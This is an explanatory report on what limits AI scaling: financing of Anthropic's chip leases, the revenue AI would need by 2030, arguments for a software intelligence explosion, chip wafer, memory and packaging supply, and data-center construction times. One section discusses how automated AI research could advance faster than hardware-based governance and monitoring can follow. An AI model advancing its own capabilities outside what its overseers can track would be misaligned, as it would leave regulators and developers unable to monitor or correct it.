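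Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limiting factor in the near term. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of AI systems by 2028. At the prices of the Anthropic deals, the chips would cost up to $700 billion and the buildings about $200 billion. Forkast reported that by August 2026, Blackstone was talking to investors about a second package for Anthropic, worth about $36 billion.

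It is less clear how far the method can be extended. Broadcom supported all but 13 percent of the chip debt, and that remainder relied on Anthropic and the machines. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is close to spending more than its cash flow. A fall in demand for AI would hurt the developers, the data center owners and the guarantors at the same time.

Anthropic also sold shares, first in a $65 billion funding round and then in a public offering in November 2026. Forkast describes share sales and chip-lease debt as separate ways of paying for the same expansion. Unlike the chip leases, shares require no fixed payments, so they suit spending with uncertain returns. The funding round alone raised more than the $50 billion Anthropic had planned to invest in US infrastructure, but that money also has to cover the company's other costs.

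### What AI revenue would have to do

Lenders and shareholders can pay for chips before customers do, but they expect revenue to follow. As a rough illustration, suppose AI capital spending is $0.7 trillion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, then doubles each year to reach $8 trillion in 2030. Spending over the five years would total about $15.7 trillion. If the equipment lasts five years, the length of Anthropic's TPU lease, its owners would need revenue in 2030 to cover a fifth of that total, or about $3.1 trillion.

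AI companies also have costs besides compute. Compute accounted for $6.8 billion of Anthropic's $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025, or 70 percent, according to figures compiled by Epoch AI. If the same proportion held across the industry, it would have to earn about $4.5 trillion in 2030 to break even, roughly 4 percent of current world output.

You and Bye cite an estimate that generative AI's total revenue was nearly $200 billion a year in mid-2026. To reach $4.5 trillion in 2030, it would have to multiply by about 2.2 each year for four years. Revenue has recently grown faster. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic was also covering more of its costs and told investors to expect a profitable third quarter, according to Financial Times figures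 cited by Willison (2026).

Spending could therefore keep doubling even if revenue growth slowed a lot. But if revenue grew by only 50 percent a year, it would reach about $1 trillion in 2030, less than a quarter of the costs. You and Bye see a risk that better coding agents caused only a temporary jump in 2026, as ChatGPT's release did in 2023. They think continued growth depends partly on whether further advances open up other kinds of office work. The calculation leaves out the money cloud companies make by using AI to sell advertisements, which would make the target easier to reach, and profits for investors, which would make it harder.

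### How AI could speed up its own software

Algorithmic ideas are another source of slack, and AI itself might produce more of them. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that AI systems able to do every task in AI research, from choosing questions to training new models, could cause rapid and accelerating progress without any new chips. They call this a software intelligence explosion, where "software" means everything that improves AI apart from hardware, including training methods, data and the programs that help a model use tools.

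The argument starts from the claim that AI could supply far more researchers. Training a model takes much more compute than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that within a few years they could run millions. The first automated researchers might be so inefficient that ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts, but better software would soon reduce the compute each copy needs. The efficiency of AI software had been doubling about every six months, and Eth and Davidson guess that with so much extra research it might double every month or two.

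Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which speeds up progress, but further improvements become harder to find, which slows it down. In a simplified example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers need just a month and a half, and later doublings can come faster still. Progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

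Eth and Davidson express this condition with a number *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If A is the level of software and Q is total research, then in suitable units

A = Q^r

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, new research arrives at a rate proportional to A. It follows that each doubling of A takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is greater than one, this factor is less than one and progress accelerates. The condition for an explosion is therefore that each doubling of research input must yield more than one doubling of software. The table shows what different values of *r* would mean if the first doubling took a month.

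| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings (a 32-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 31 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 10 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 months |

Even an *r* of 0.7, at which progress slows down, gives a 32-fold gain within a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly as fast as AI was improving in 2025 from software, better chips and higher spending combined. Fully automated research could for about a year make up for a slowdown in construction without causing an explosion. With *r* above one, growth would keep speeding up until it approached physical limits or *r* fell.

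Estimates of *r* are based on research done by humans. Epoch AI's central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to include gains these figures miss, especially new capabilities, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because their scenario holds hardware fixed. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the chance that software alone would sustain accelerating progress at about 50 percent, assuming people don't choose to slow it down.

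The allowance for fixed hardware is the most uncertain part of the estimate. Human researchers improved algorithms while their compute was growing rapidly, and larger experiments may account for much of that progress. Each increase in compute may also have revealed easy improvements that nobody would have found with a fixed amount. If growing compute accounted for half of the progress in image recognition, *r* would fall from 1.4 to 0.7, too low for an explosion. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments, and that researchers can often predict the results of large training runs from small ones.

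Another obstacle is that a new model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. If each run were shorter than the last, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

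Davidson and colleagues also consider AI that designs better chips and robots that build more of them. They think each is more likely than software to sustain acceleration on its own, with a chance of about 65 percent for chip design and 80 percent for robots. Both would still depend on making new hardware, so factories and lead times would still matter.

### A new algorithm that needs few chips

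Steven Byrnes expects a jump in AI capability that requires neither large data centers nor AI that improves itself. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in almost every field. He expects a different learning algorithm, more like the human brain's, to reach it. His main evidence is that the brain's design is simple enough for the genome to specify, yet has allowed people to learn farming, science and business without any redesign.

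Byrnes guesses that such an algorithm could reach human level on about one gaming GPU, including all its training. That would be less than a thousandth of the compute developers were using to train language models in 2022. He thinks that once the approach had produced anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of further research and two years of calendar time.

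This is the clearest case of a compute overhang. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably installed at the end of 2025, and a single H100 should do the work of at least one gaming GPU. Byrnes expects enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. Some people favor developing advanced AI sooner so that the overhang has less time to grow. In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes wrote that this argument is weak if his compute estimate is roughly right. Existing chips would already be more than enough, so a few years of slower construction would make little difference.

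The scenario depends on a discovery that nobody has made. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely come from a sudden breakthrough that could have happened years earlier, though he gives a few examples, such as wheels on suitcases. He also expects language models to remain ordinary research tools that will not find the new algorithm themselves.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, questions how new the algorithm would have to be. Human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning, as language models do. A successor that shared most of their design might also need large amounts of compute. Byrnes himself estimates that human-level AI is five to 25 years away, so even if he is right, the discovery could come long after a slowdown in compute begins.

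### What governments could see

If progress depends on construction, outsiders can follow much of it. Epoch AI could identify the five sites in Anthropic's expansion, their power capacity and the debt financing each one, even though lenders had committed the money before construction began.

A software intelligence explosion would be much harder to follow from outside, because a developer's AI could become many times more capable while its chips and power use stayed the same. Forethought warns that most proposals for governing AI rely on hardware, for instance by tracking chips or requiring safety tests above a certain amount of training compute. Eth and Davidson want developers to measure their software progress, report it to trusted outsiders, and test how well new models can do AI research. They also suggest that developers agree not to exceed some rate of progress, such as five times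 the recent pace, without strong precautions. Regulators would at least know which companies to inspect, because running millions of automated researchers takes very many chips.

In Byrnes's scenario, they would not know even that. He expects that once the new algorithm is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train it, and that knowing where every large data center is would help only marginally.

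## How much spare chip-making capacity is left

Investors' money can buy more AI chips only if factories can make them. For several years, factories met much of the demand by switching capacity from other products to AI. An AI chip combines three scarce inputs from separate production lines, and the amount of capacity still available to switch differs for each.

### The three inputs

Logic wafers are silicon discs on which a chip factory, or fab, prints the circuits that do the arithmetic. The fab then cuts each wafer into pieces called dies. Manufacturers name each generation of the process, or node, after a length in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer nodes. Most AI chips of 2025 came from TSMC's 5-nanometer family, while the main new designs of 2026 use its 3-nanometer node. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's advanced wafers.

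High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, consists of stacked memory chips that hold data and feed it quickly to the logic dies. Advanced packaging joins the memory to the logic dies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them.

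Let W, M and K be the wafers, memory and packaging available for AI chips in a year, and let *w*, *m* and *k* be the amounts that one chip needs. The number of finished chips is

N = min(W/*w*, M/*m*, K/*k*)

If there are wafers for ten million chips, packaging for nine million and memory for eight million, factories can finish eight million chips. More wafers would not increase output unless the supply of memory also grew.

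### What AI chips used in 2025

Epoch AI estimated what share of the world's supply of wafers, memory and packaging went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips. It started from estimated chip sales and added Nvidia's and AMD's stocks of parts and unsold chips. It then used each chip's size, memory and manufacturing losses to calculate how much of each input was required, and divided that by the world's supply.

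| Input | World supply for 2025 chips | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3 to 5 nanometers | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
| High-bandwidth memory | about $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |

The supply figures are estimates. Epoch AI inferred the number of logic wafers from TSMC's revenue and likely wafer prices, and took the size of the memory market from Micron and packaging capacity from industry analysts.

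Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC quickly expanded its packaging capacity, from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, and the four designers' share of that capacity fell to 80 to 85 percent. Memory then became the bottleneck. Some of the extra memory for American designers was a one-time gain, because Chinese companies had been large buyers until US export controls ended those sales. Samsung alone shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to China in December 2024.

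Epoch AI calls logic a "softer constraint" in this period. TSMC's advanced fabs were busy, but AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding makers of phones and computers, without waiting for a new fab. From a starting share of 12 percent, such bidding could multiply their supply by at most 1/0.12, or about eight, which is three doublings. The practical limit is lower. Epoch AI warns against treating the remaining 88 percent as unused capacity. It includes wafers for Apple and Qualcomm, wafers for AI designers outside the four, such as Meta and Microsoft, and any error in the estimates.

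### Why 12 percent and 60 percent are not one series

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much higher share. Its model, published in March, projects that AI will take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. The 2026 figure and Epoch AI's 12 percent measure different things, so the gap between them does not show a fivefold jump in one year.

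Epoch AI calculates AI's share of all wafers from 3 to 5 nanometers, whereas SemiAnalysis calculates its share of the 3-nanometer node alone. SemiAnalysis also counts more chips as AI, including the ordinary processors and networking chips used alongside AI accelerators in data centers. AI's share of the 3-nanometer node can also rise without AI taking wafers from anyone. When Nvidia moves from a 5-nanometer-class design to a 3-nanometer one, it frees wafers on the older node, and when phone makers move to 2 nanometers, they leave more of the 3-nanometer node to AI.

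Chiam and colleagues expect phones to use 437,000 3-nanometer wafers in 2026, which allows a rough estimate of AI's use. Phones account for most of the roughly 40 percent of 3-nanometer output that does not go to AI, so total output must be at least a million wafers, and AI's part at least 600,000. That would be nearly a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of advanced wafer supply in 2025, when the four designers used about 400,000 wafers. AI chips still made on 5-nanometer lines would raise the 2026 share, and growth in total supply would lower it. AI's share of advanced wafers is rising fast but probably remains well below 60 percent in 2026.

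### Moving wafers from phones to AI

Phones are the largest remaining source of 3-nanometer wafers that AI could take over. Chiam and colleagues calculated what TSMC could make if phone companies gave up part of their 2026 allocation. Rubin is Nvidia's newest generation of AI chip, and TPU v7 is Google's.

| Phone wafers moved to AI | Number of wafers | Extra Rubin chips | Or extra TPU v7 chips |
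|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

A Rubin is faster than a GB200, but even at the GB200's speed, 0.7 million Rubins would equal about 1.8 million H100s, roughly a tenth of the stock installed at the end of 2025. A single reallocation would supply them without a new fab.

The extra chips would also need packaging and memory. Each Rubin carries about 288 gigabytes of HBM, so 0.7 million would need about 200 million gigabytes, or 1.6 billion gigabits. That is close to 5 percent of the roughly 35 billion gigabits of total HBM demand that SemiAnalysis's figures imply for 2026. All three suppliers had effectively sold out, so the memory would have to come from phones and computers too.

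### The same diversion in memory

HBM and the ordinary memory in phones and computers are both forms of DRAM, and they compete for the same wafers. A bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times as much in the generation that Rubin uses. At four to one, the memory for 700,000 Rubins would displace about 6.5 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, a 10 percent fall in shipments of consumer devices frees about 11 billion gigabits, so a fall of about 6 percent would free enough capacity for those Rubins.

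Because of the same ratio, this reserve would run down quickly. Chiam and colleagues note that a 25 percent fall in shipments would release memory equal to nearly 80 percent of the year's HBM demand. But converting that memory to HBM at three or four to one would meet only 20 to 27 percent of the demand. Data centers also need more ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's new systems carry 1,536 gigabytes of it for each host processor, three times as much as before.

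In March, SemiAnalysis expected consumer shipments to fall by 10 to 15 percent in 2026 and thought memory makers had already planned for this. It judged that a 10 percent fall would free memory equal to about 3 percent of total DRAM demand, too little to ease the shortage much. HBM was already absorbing most of the growth in DRAM capacity. In April, TSMC reported in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that higher memory prices had slightly weakened demand for PCs and phones, though expensive phones were still selling well.

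Memory makers have less financial incentive to favor HBM than they once did. HBM used to earn them much higher margins than ordinary DRAM, but the shortage has raised ordinary DRAM prices so much that its margins now match or exceed those on existing HBM contracts. AI companies would therefore have to pay more to divert more wafers to HBM. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI, which expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027.

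### Why new factories come late

TSMC did not increase its investment much in response to the AI boom until 2025. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, a newsletter article from January 2026, points out that TSMC's capital spending was roughly flat after a large increase in 2021, and fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024. TSMC's totals imply that it spent about $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022, and about $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024. Cloud companies, however, began raising their own spending soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

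TSMC raised its spending to $40.9 billion in 2025. On its January call (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), it set a budget of $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said a new fab takes two to three years to build. He expected the 2026 spending to add almost no output that year, a little in 2027, and significant amounts only in 2028 and 2029. On the April call, he added that a finished fab needs another one to two years to reach full production.

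Caution made commercial sense for TSMC because most of a fab's cost comes before it produces anything, and the owner bears that cost even if demand fails to appear. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about the budget and that careless investment would be a disaster. Adding up customers' forecasts can also overstate demand, because several companies may each be planning to win the same business. Stratechery argues that TSMC's caution passes the risk to the cloud companies, which lose revenue if they have too few chips in 2028.

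In the meantime, TSMC is getting more from its existing fabs. It is converting 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer production, sharing equipment between nodes, and closing two old fabs to make room for newer work. Chiam and colleagues expect its 3-nanometer lines to run above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. These measures also use up slack, because TSMC can convert a tool only once and a line already running above nominal capacity has little room to increase output.

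### Rivals, newer nodes and better designs

Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, and the shortage gives customers a reason to try them. Tesla has given Samsung part of the work on two of its AI chips, and Samsung has begun supplying chips for Nvidia's data center business. Stratechery argues that a viable competitor would increase capacity both by adding its own fabs and by pressuring TSMC to build more.

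Neither effect would come soon. Wei estimates that a customer needs two to three years to design a product for a new process and another one to two years to raise production. A company that switched in 2026 would get large volumes around 2029 or later. And if TSMC has 90 percent of advanced production, doubling its rivals' output would raise the world's supply by only 10 percent.

Packaging capacity is easier to find outside TSMC. TSMC has outsourced some packaging to specialist firms, and Amazon and Google are adopting Intel's alternative packaging for some of their chips. SemiAnalysis judged in March that packaging was tight but easing. Four months later, on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said TSMC's packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's help. Spare packaging capacity can evidently disappear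 within months when chip designs grow larger and orders rise.

Newer nodes relieve the shortage by adding fabs and drawing phone makers away from the 3-nanometer lines that AI companies want. They also fit more circuits on each wafer, though each generation's gain is moderate. TSMC expects its next node, due in 2028, to fit close to 20 percent more circuits on a wafer than its 2-nanometer process.

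Better chip design does more to stretch the supply of logic wafers, but it also increases the pressure on memory. Wei said performance had roughly doubled or tripled with each recent Nvidia generation, on only slightly newer processes. Designers achieve part of that gain by adding memory. Rubin has 50 percent more HBM than the first Blackwell chips, and the planned Rubin Ultra has about four times as much as Rubin.

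### Supply in late 2026

In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Part of the increase pays for higher tool prices rather than more tools, and 2-nanometer capacity costs substantially more than the same amount of 3-nanometer capacity. In October, TSMC raised its 2026 sales growth forecast to 44 percent but left the budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

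TSMC also gave new dates on its October call, according to a Chinese transcript that Zhang (张) published in *台积电法说会*. It had nearly 20 fabs under construction and expected its 2-nanometer capacity to more than double in 2027. TSMC normally stops expanding a node once it reaches its planned size, but it made an exception for 3 nanometers. New 3-nanometer fabs should start production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter, and in Japan and at a second Taiwanese site in 2028. Supply will therefore grow noticeably in 2027, mostly from fabs that TSMC began before its 2026 budget.

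Chip sales have not slowed yet. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter it announced in November, up 110 percent from a year earlier. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that the company's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion. Revenue overstates growth in output when prices rise, but higher prices alone are unlikely to explain a doubling.

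TSMC's revenue is one way to check how much of this growth has come from phones. The table shows its total revenue multiplied by the share it reports for each category, in billions of dollars. High-performance computing includes AI chips, but also processors for PCs and ordinary servers.

| Period | High-performance computing | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Average quarter of 2025 | 17.7 (58%) | 8.8 (29%) |
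| First quarter of 2026 | 21.9 (61%) | 9.3 (26%) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 26.5 (66%) | 8.8 (22%) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 31.8 (68%) | 9.8 (21%) |

Phones' share of TSMC's revenue fell by eight percentage points, but phone revenue rose slightly. TSMC makes chips mostly for expensive phones, whose buyers care less about memory prices. An analyst on the January call said TSMC's average wafer price was rising by around 20 percent a year, so the number of phone wafers may have fallen by about a tenth. Most of the growth in computing revenue must have come from higher prices, new 2-nanometer lines and more output from older lines.

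The capacity used for phone chips is also small compared with current growth. If all of TSMC's third-quarter phone revenue had gone to high-performance computing, that category would have been 31 percent larger. It grew 22 percent in that quarter alone, so capacity shifted from phones could sustain that pace for less than two quarters. Making fewer PC and server processors could free more capacity, although AI data centers increasingly need server processors too.

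If AI's share of all wafers made at 5 nanometers and newer stopped rising while AI companies still wanted more chips, the spare logic capacity would be gone. This test requires a share that is counted the same way each year and includes the supporting processors and networking chips in AI data centers. Epoch AI's estimates are the closest published series, but they end in 2025 and leave out those supporting chips.

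After that point, AI chip output could grow only as fast as new fabs and better designs allowed. The total computing power of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5 times a year. If better chips contribute a factor of 1.35, as estimated in the discussion of Nesov's forecast, wafer production for AI has to grow about 85 percent a year to sustain that rate. On the July call, an analyst said TSMC had earlier planned growth of about 25 percent a year for its 3- and 5-nanometer nodes from 2022 to 2027, and about 70 percent a year for 2 nanometers from 2026 to 2028. Wei replied that the plans were now larger but gave no number.

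## How long data centers and their power supply take

The extra AI chips that TSMC's new fabs will make from 2027 will need buildings with power and cooling. It can take more than four years to go from buying land to opening a data center, according to SemiAnalysis's *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Construction often takes less than half that time, and permits and power take much of the rest. A company that already owns land with a grid connection can therefore open a data center years before one that starts from nothing. Large cloud companies routinely buy land in several places before they decide where to build.

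### Permits

Permit times depend on the location and the power source. At Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle and OpenAI, the permits for on-site power became the main problem. The original plan was for two gas-fired power plants, each emitting just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which stricter rules apply. The state received the applications in November 2025 and aimed to decide by late April 2026. In March, after about 7,155 public comments, it ordered a hearing and moved its target date to July.

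Oracle withdrew the applications in April and proposed fuel cells, which emit much less. But fuel cells also run on gas, and the site had no pipeline. New Mexico had refused to let one cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. In October, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) reported that Oracle still said the project was on track but had issued a legal notice that could protect it from some costs of delay.

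### Grid connections and on-site power

Waits for a grid connection have reached seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The *Midyear Outlook* from the property company CBRE reports waits of more than ten years in some markets. These are the most crowded markets, and developers can often find a faster connection elsewhere.

Data center developers can also generate their own power. Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, found that projects with on-site power, alone or combined with a grid connection, made up less than 10 percent of large projects but nearly half of announced capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that at least three of the seven US sites in OpenAI's Stargate program will use on-site gas plants to avoid grid queues. An analyst put the price of US gas turbine orders at $2,500 per kilowatt, or $2.5 billion per gigawatt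 (Utility Dive, October 2025). A large AI data center costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so paying for turbines makes sense if they let the rest of the equipment start work sooner.

Large turbines have long waits of their own. Jaffe (2026) reported in August that GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts, with deliveries scheduled for 2031. Siemens Energy's backlog was 69 gigawatts and Mitsubishi's was 35. GE Vernova shipped 3 gigawatts in the latest quarter while signing orders and reservations for 20. Even at its production target for the third quarter of 2026, 20 gigawatts a year, GE Vernova would take almost six years to clear its backlog. Data centers are only some of the customers in these queues, and many data centers use smaller turbines derived from aircraft engines. Project Jupiter's plan for one of its two plants listed 34 turbines of two makes, "depending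 on availability for purchase."

Data centers also need transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, which controls and protects the circuits. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* gives waits of 128 to 144 weeks for power transformers and 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that one transformer component took three to five years to arrive. Manufacturers are expanding, but a new production line can take two to three years. Buyers pay deposits to hold a place in the queue, which favors companies with plenty of cash.

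The grid also has some slack, because operators size it for the few hours a year when demand peaks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a data center can get power it could not otherwise get by agreeing to cut its use sharply for 1 to 5 percent of the time. Such agreements can bring a site into operation without a new power plant, but only until data centers have used up the spare capacity.

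### Construction, cooling and chips

Once work begins, a large data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Wang. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by the satellite data company SynMax, used satellite images to follow 138 US projects due to open in 2025. The median project took about five months less than planners had come to expect, and large sites were generally no slower than small ones. SynMax attributes this to standard designs and factory-made modules. The median excludes extreme delays and the very fastest projects.

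Constructing a data center's building is often quicker than installing the equipment inside. In March 2025, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius in four months. The walls went up quickly, but some suppliers delivered late, and the cooling and electrical equipment took longer to install than planned. By October, the site had enough chillers, which remove heat from the cooling water, for only 25 megawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that DataOne finished the 50 megawatts in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months, which they still consider very fast.

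Chips come near the end of construction. Amazon usually buys servers and network equipment a few months before a data center opens, according to Bryant. Most large sites open one building at a time, so the first chips can be running long before the last building is finished.

### From groundbreaking to one gigawatt

Epoch AI tracks large sites through satellite images, permits and company statements, and records three milestones. It dates the start of construction to when land clearing or building work becomes visible or appears in local permits. It dates first operation to the earliest sign that the site is drawing power or that a finished building has its cooling and power equipment. If Epoch AI knows only when the roof was finished, it adds 150 days for installing the interior, server racks and network, or longer if the cooling or power equipment is still missing. The third milestone is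 one gigawatt of facility power, which a site can reach well before it is complete.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the time from the start of construction to reaching one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. These times were partly forecasts, since no site had yet reached one gigawatt. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

Epoch AI expected five sites to pass one gigawatt in the first seven months of 2026. The table compares those forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates of IT power from late November. Facility power is IT power multiplied by 1.2 for sites run by large cloud companies and by 1.4 for other sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses these ratios by default.

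| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | IT power, late November 2026 | Approximate facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon New Carlisle (for Anthropic) | January | 1,037 MW | 1.2 GW |
| Colossus 2 | February | 1,246 MW | 1.7 GW |
| Microsoft Fayetteville, near Atlanta | March | 636 MW | 0.8 GW |
| Meta Prometheus | May | 676 MW | 0.8 GW |
| Stargate Abilene | July | 824 MW | 1.2 GW |

Microsoft's and Meta's sites were probably still below one gigawatt six to eight months after the forecast dates. Colossus 2 had about 560,000 H100-equivalents in early April, which need only about 0.65 gigawatts of facility power, so it passed one gigawatt at least two months late. New Carlisle also appears to have missed its date by about two months. In June, Epoch AI did not expect Abilene to be complete until November. Each estimate has about a one in five chance of being off by more than a factor of 1.4,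 but the forecasts all seem to have been too early. A gigawatt site therefore realistically takes more than a year to build, and Abilene's developer planned on two years.

### How xAI built Colossus in 122 days

xAI built the first phase of its original Colossus data center in 122 days in 2024, after being told that it would take two years. It saved the most time by using an existing building, a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, as the investment firm BOND notes. That removed the need to clear land or put up walls and a roof. xAI also used gas turbines on the site, and Epoch AI says it may have installed them before it had permits.

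The first phase was also much smaller than a gigawatt site. Its roughly 100,000 H100s needed about 145 megawatts of IT power, or around 200 megawatts with cooling and other losses. xAI didn't double the number of chips until the following February.

Meta saved time at one site by putting GPUs in large fabric tents, with factory-made power and cooling units, while the permanent buildings were unfinished. It cleared the land in late April 2025 and had the first structures up eight weeks later. SynMax ranks the project as the fastest in its 2025 data. Meta's average across 11 projects was slower than the industry's, so the speed was probably due more to the tents than to the company.

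Developers can repeat some of these shortcuts more often than others. Empty factories on suitable sites are slack, and their number is limited. Tents and factory-made modules can shorten any number of projects if the power arrives in time. But they don't make a pipeline or a large turbine arrive sooner, so fast construction saves little time at a site like Project Jupiter.

### Why the record site's compute grows faster than its power

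Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. It also found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

Most of the difference comes from newer chips, which do more per watt. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in energy efficiency at about 40 percent a year, and

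2.3 × 1.4 = 3.2

which almost matches the measured 3.3. The close match is partly luck, because the compute trend rests on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI varied the data within their likely errors, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

Colossus 2 held the record in late November with about 1.48 million H100-equivalents, very close to the trend value of 1.4 million for that date. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Google's Goodnight campus in Texas could then reach 2 million, and QTS Cedar Rapids could reach 3.5 million by November 2027, which would bring the record back close to its trend. About a year without a new record would not necessarily slow AI as a whole, because companies can spread new capacity over more sites. It would matter most for a developer that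 wanted to do a very large training run at one site.

### How much of 2026's planned capacity is late

In February 2026, the energy data firm Sightline Climate (2026) forecast that 30 to 50 percent of the data center capacity due that year would open late. It counted 777 projects larger than 50 megawatts announced since 2024. About 140 of these, totaling at least 16 gigawatts, were due in 2026. About 5 gigawatts were under construction, and another 11 showed no visible progress. In 2025, 26 percent of expected capacity was delayed, and developers postponed a further 10 percent of projects with little publicity.

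Even so, the forecast implied a record year. Half of the 16 gigawatts would be 8 gigawatts, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), using the same firm's data, reported nearly 6 for 2025. If the count of sites under construction was right, developers would have to start and finish at least 3 gigawatts within the year to reach 8, so the forecast looks optimistic.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline's count was far too low. By their own estimates, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Data from SynMax support them, putting US additions in 2025 at about 11 gigawatts, nearly twice Sightline's worldwide figure. Sightline's database leaves out smaller projects and any announced before 2024, many of which would have opened in 2025.

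Many announced projects were never likely to open on time. Developers often announce several sites at once to see which gets power and permits first, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. Knuhtsen and colleagues looked at Data City, a proposed 5-gigawatt campus in Texas that was supposed to open its first 300 megawatts in 2026. They found no sign of construction, and little on the developer's website except a contact button. At Cloudburst, another Texas project, the developer had promised only 50 megawatts for 2026, but some trackers counted the full 1.2 gigawatts. Requests for grid power are inflated in the same way. In April, the main Texas grid operator was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the highest demand it had ever met.

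Reported delays also include some cancellations. Sightline had recorded only nine canceled projects by February, but Wang said in *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar 2026) that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead. The share of announced capacity that is delayed therefore depends partly on how many weak projects companies announce, and it can rise even in a year when a record number of data centers open.

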